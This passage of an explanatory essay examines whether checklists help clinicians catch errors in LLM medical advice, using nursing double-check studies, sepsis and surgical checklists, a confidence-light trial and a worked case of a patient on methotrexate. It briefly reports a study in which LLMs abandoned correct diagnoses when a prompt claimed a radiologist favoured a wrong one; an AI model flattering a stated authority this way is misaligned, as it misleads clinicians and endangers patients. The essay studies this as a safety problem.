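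Independent checks are extremely rare on real wards. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, report on observers who followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
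| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double-checking made no clear difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nearly all the double checks were primed, so this result is evidence against primed checks. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether checking independently would have helped.

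Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the rules didn't require it, and errors were less common for those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). People may check more carefully when they have their own reason to, or more careful nurses may be the ones who choose to check. But the intervals for mandatory and voluntary checks overlap so much that the two may not differ.

Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older trial in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. If the checks in that trial had taken as long, preventing one error would have taken about 124 hours of nurses' time. The older trial probably missed many errors, so the true figure may be much lower.

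*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* uses observations on children's wards to explain why so few checks are independent. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but with too few staff and too little time, the second mostly just signed. Some nurses thought a full check was pointless for a familiar drug, and one said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That nurse was probably right nearly every time, and people also stop checking AI advice because it is nearly always right.

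According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, the second nurse in a double check should compare the prepared dose with the original order before learning what the first nurse concluded. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* responds to Koyama and colleagues by recommending that hospitals keep such checks and use them judiciously. But the institute ranks checklists and double checks fourth among seven ways to reduce medication errors.

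### Lists by topic and lists by kind of error

The case for a checklist for AI advice depends on four premises: the errors are of known, recurring kinds; clinicians can verify each item quickly; they do so independently of the advice; and they actually complete the list. Evidence from surgery and nursing suggests that the last two often don't hold even when clinicians check human work.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how the list is organised. Hospitals usually organise their checks by topic, with extra care for insulin, chemotherapy or small children. If the 200 harmful answers are spread evenly across the 10,000 consultations, a list that covers a tenth of the consultations can catch at most 20 harmful answers.

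*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, is weak evidence for having a second person check the preparation of every drug. Units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked all drugs. Units that checked no drugs had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. If the checks caused these differences, checking a few drugs would be worse than checking none. More likely, units with many known errors had responded by adding checks for the riskiest drugs.

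A list organised by kind of error doesn't need the errors to gather in any specialty. An invented reference is an invented reference whether the patient has asthma or a broken hip. Several kinds recur in tests and audits of LLMs, including omissions, made-up statements and misread abbreviations. The next table invents a mix of errors and a catch rate for each item:

| Kind of error | Harmful answers | Share the item catches | Caught |
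|---|---|---|---|
| Something the patient needed is missing | 120 | 30% | 36 |
| Invented or misquoted source | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Misread abbreviation or drug name | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Outdated patient data | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Wrong diagnosis or other misjudgement | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Total | 200 | | 77 |

The list catches 77 errors wherever they occur, nearly four times as many as the topic list could catch at best. The total depends mainly on the item for omissions. Perfecting the items for sources, abbreviations and patient data would catch only 12 more errors, while doubling the catch rate for omissions would catch 36 more.

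It is hard to write a checklist item that catches omissions. A reviewer can easily answer "no" to "Is anything missing?" A fixed list of required steps works better, but each list covers only one disease. American hospitals have one for severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which requires blood cultures before antibiotics. That list could have helped the patient with the infected heart valve only if someone had already suspected sepsis.

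A checklist item that works in any specialty has to make the clinician produce something specific. For example, the clinician could name the most dangerous disease that fits the symptoms and point to the step in the plan that would detect or treat it. If there is no such step, the omission is obvious. The item depends on the clinician thinking of the right disease, which is why the table gives it a catch rate of only 30%.

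### How long an item takes

Checklist items probably help clinicians catch wrong AI advice only if they take less effort than working through the case alone. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If a checklist item takes as long as working through the case, a busy clinician will tick it without doing the check.

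Some kinds of error pass this test easily. A clinician can find out in a minute whether a cited article exists, and in seconds whether a kidney result is from last week or last year. Checking for a missing step or a wrong diagnosis takes much longer. In the invented mix, the quick items cover 50 of the 200 harmful answers and the slow ones cover the other 150, so a short list of quick items would be popular but would miss most of the harmful answers.

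Even a checklist item that sounds objective can be hard to verify. The American sepsis rules set a time limit for each step, counted from the moment sepsis began. In a study of three hospitals, people reviewing the same records agreed on that moment in only 36% of cases (cited in Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*). Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a doctor had completed the steps on time.

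### Keeping the check independent

A clinician who reads the advice before going through a checklist is doing a primed check, as nearly all the nurses did in the study by Westbrook and colleagues. The list can reduce this problem if its items send the clinician back to the original facts. A clinician can quickly answer yes to "Does the drug list in the advice look right?", so a better item is "Ask the patient what she takes and compare", which brings in information that the AI's answer can't have influenced.

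A hospital might prefer to have an AI system complete the list because it can go through every item in seconds, but the trial by Everett and colleagues suggested that AI systems can be primed too. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five LLMs 200 cases involving the mouth and jaw. Without a hint, the models were right in 53.5% to 65.0% of cases. When the prompt added that a radiologist had found the case consistent with a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%. The models ran without their extended reasoning features and might resist such hints better with them.

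### Whether anyone completes the list

In surgery, a nurse reads the checklist aloud to the whole team, so anyone can notice if the surgeon skips an item. A clinician usually consults an LLM alone, so nobody else would notice if the clinician didn't complete the checklist.

Staff often skip steps on other checklists. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Only the dose check had a completion rate close to half, at 48%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, American hospitals follow all the steps of the sepsis list in about 49% of cases on average. They also warn that a list can turn into paperwork when regulators use it to measure performance. Hospitals may then improve their records more than their care.

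The Dutch surgical teams completed their checklist in 39% of cases. If clinicians completed the invented list at the same rate, they would catch about 30 harmful answers instead of 77. Software could make items harder to skip by requiring a typed answer instead of a tick, but this would take longer, and people in a hurry could still type an answer without doing the check.

### A traffic light for AI advice

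No trial appears to have tested a checklist for clinicians to use on an LLM's advice. *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, a comparison of three LLMs, suggested a short safety checklist for finding missing information and misleading or overconfident statements, but did not test it.

The closest evidence comes from the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested warning signals. It was set up much like their first trial, except that all 72 physicians were offered flawed advice. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's six recommendations.

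Half of the physicians saw only the recommendation. The others first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. They also saw a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. To set the colour, Qazi and colleagues asked three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) for a confidence score for the recommendation and averaged the scores. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was higher but short of 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

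Physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers sound and flawed advice together. If the reminder and the light made a difference only when the advice was flawed, the gain in those three cases would be about 15 points. But some of the overall gain could have come from physicians trusting sound advice more. The trial tested the reminder and the light together, so it can't show which helped.

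The light may work less well in a clinic, for two reasons. First, the three LLMs rated errors that people had planted. Other models are more likely to share a mistake that an LLM made itself, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own work. Second, Geduk and colleagues found that when a prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a radiologist, the models they tested were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

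Half of the recommendations in the trial were also wrong, so a red light was likely to be correct. If 10,000 consultations produced 200 harmful answers, and the light turned red for 80% of those and 10% of the acceptable ones, only about one red light in seven would be correct, which could lead to alert fatigue.

A light that shows which answers deserve more attention could complement a list of what to look for in them, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

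### A specimen list and one consultation

Suppose a 68-year-old woman tells a clinic doctor that it burns when she urinates. She has been shivering since last night, and her back hurts below the ribs. This is her third urinary infection in a year. An earlier note in her record reads "RA, sats 98%", where RA stands for rheumatoid arthritis. A hospital specialist started her on methotrexate for the arthritis three months ago, but the clinic's list of her drugs is a year old.

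The doctor gives the AI system the patient's record and asks for advice. It answers that the patient has a simple bladder infection, that her oxygen level is normal on room air, and that she should take trimethoprim for three days. It cites a guideline and doesn't mention a urine culture. The advice is dangerous because trimethoprim taken with methotrexate can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. Three days is also too short if the infection has reached her kidney, as her shivering and back pain suggest.

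The doctor now uses a list of six items:

| Item | What the doctor finds | Status of the item |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the advice, write down a diagnosis and the most dangerous disease that fits | Urinary infection, possibly in the kidney | Tested on written cases, with no clear benefit over reading the AI's answer first |
| Look at the confidence light from other models | Orange, so the doctor keeps checking | Tested on written cases, together with an accuracy reminder |
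| Ask the patient what she takes now, and compare it with the plan | She takes methotrexate, so trimethoprim is unsafe | Borrowed from nurses' double checks |
| Spell out each abbreviation and see how the AI read it | The AI took "RA" for "room air" | Only proposed |
| Open the cited source | The guideline doesn't exist | Only proposed |
| Point to the step that would detect or treat the dangerous disease | There is none | Borrowed from diagnostic checklists |

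Asking about the patient's medicines helps most here, because it brings in a fact that neither the AI nor the clinic's record had. The abbreviation could also lead the doctor to the same problem, since a doctor who sees that the AI overlooked rheumatoid arthritis may wonder what the patient takes for it.

The invented guideline matters less than it seems, because three days of trimethoprim is a standard treatment for a simple bladder infection and could have been right for another patient. A doctor who rejected every answer with a bad reference would reject some good advice.

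The last item works only because the doctor had already thought of a kidney infection. The doctor finds no step for it, and so orders a urine culture and chooses a different antibiotic for a longer course.

If the six items take three minutes, a clinician who asks an AI system 40 questions a month would spend two hours a month on the list. Using the list for all 10,000 consultations would take 500 hours.

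The list also misses an error in this consultation. The woman keeps getting infections because she has a bladder tumour, but the AI and the doctor both treat this infection as an isolated event, even though the doctor has answered every item correctly. The other models may have missed the tumour too, in which case the light doesn't signal the error. The new antibiotic works, so the plan seems to have been right when she comes back feeling well. An item about repeated infections would have caught the error, but adding an item for every such clue would turn the list back into one organised by topic and make it much too long to use.
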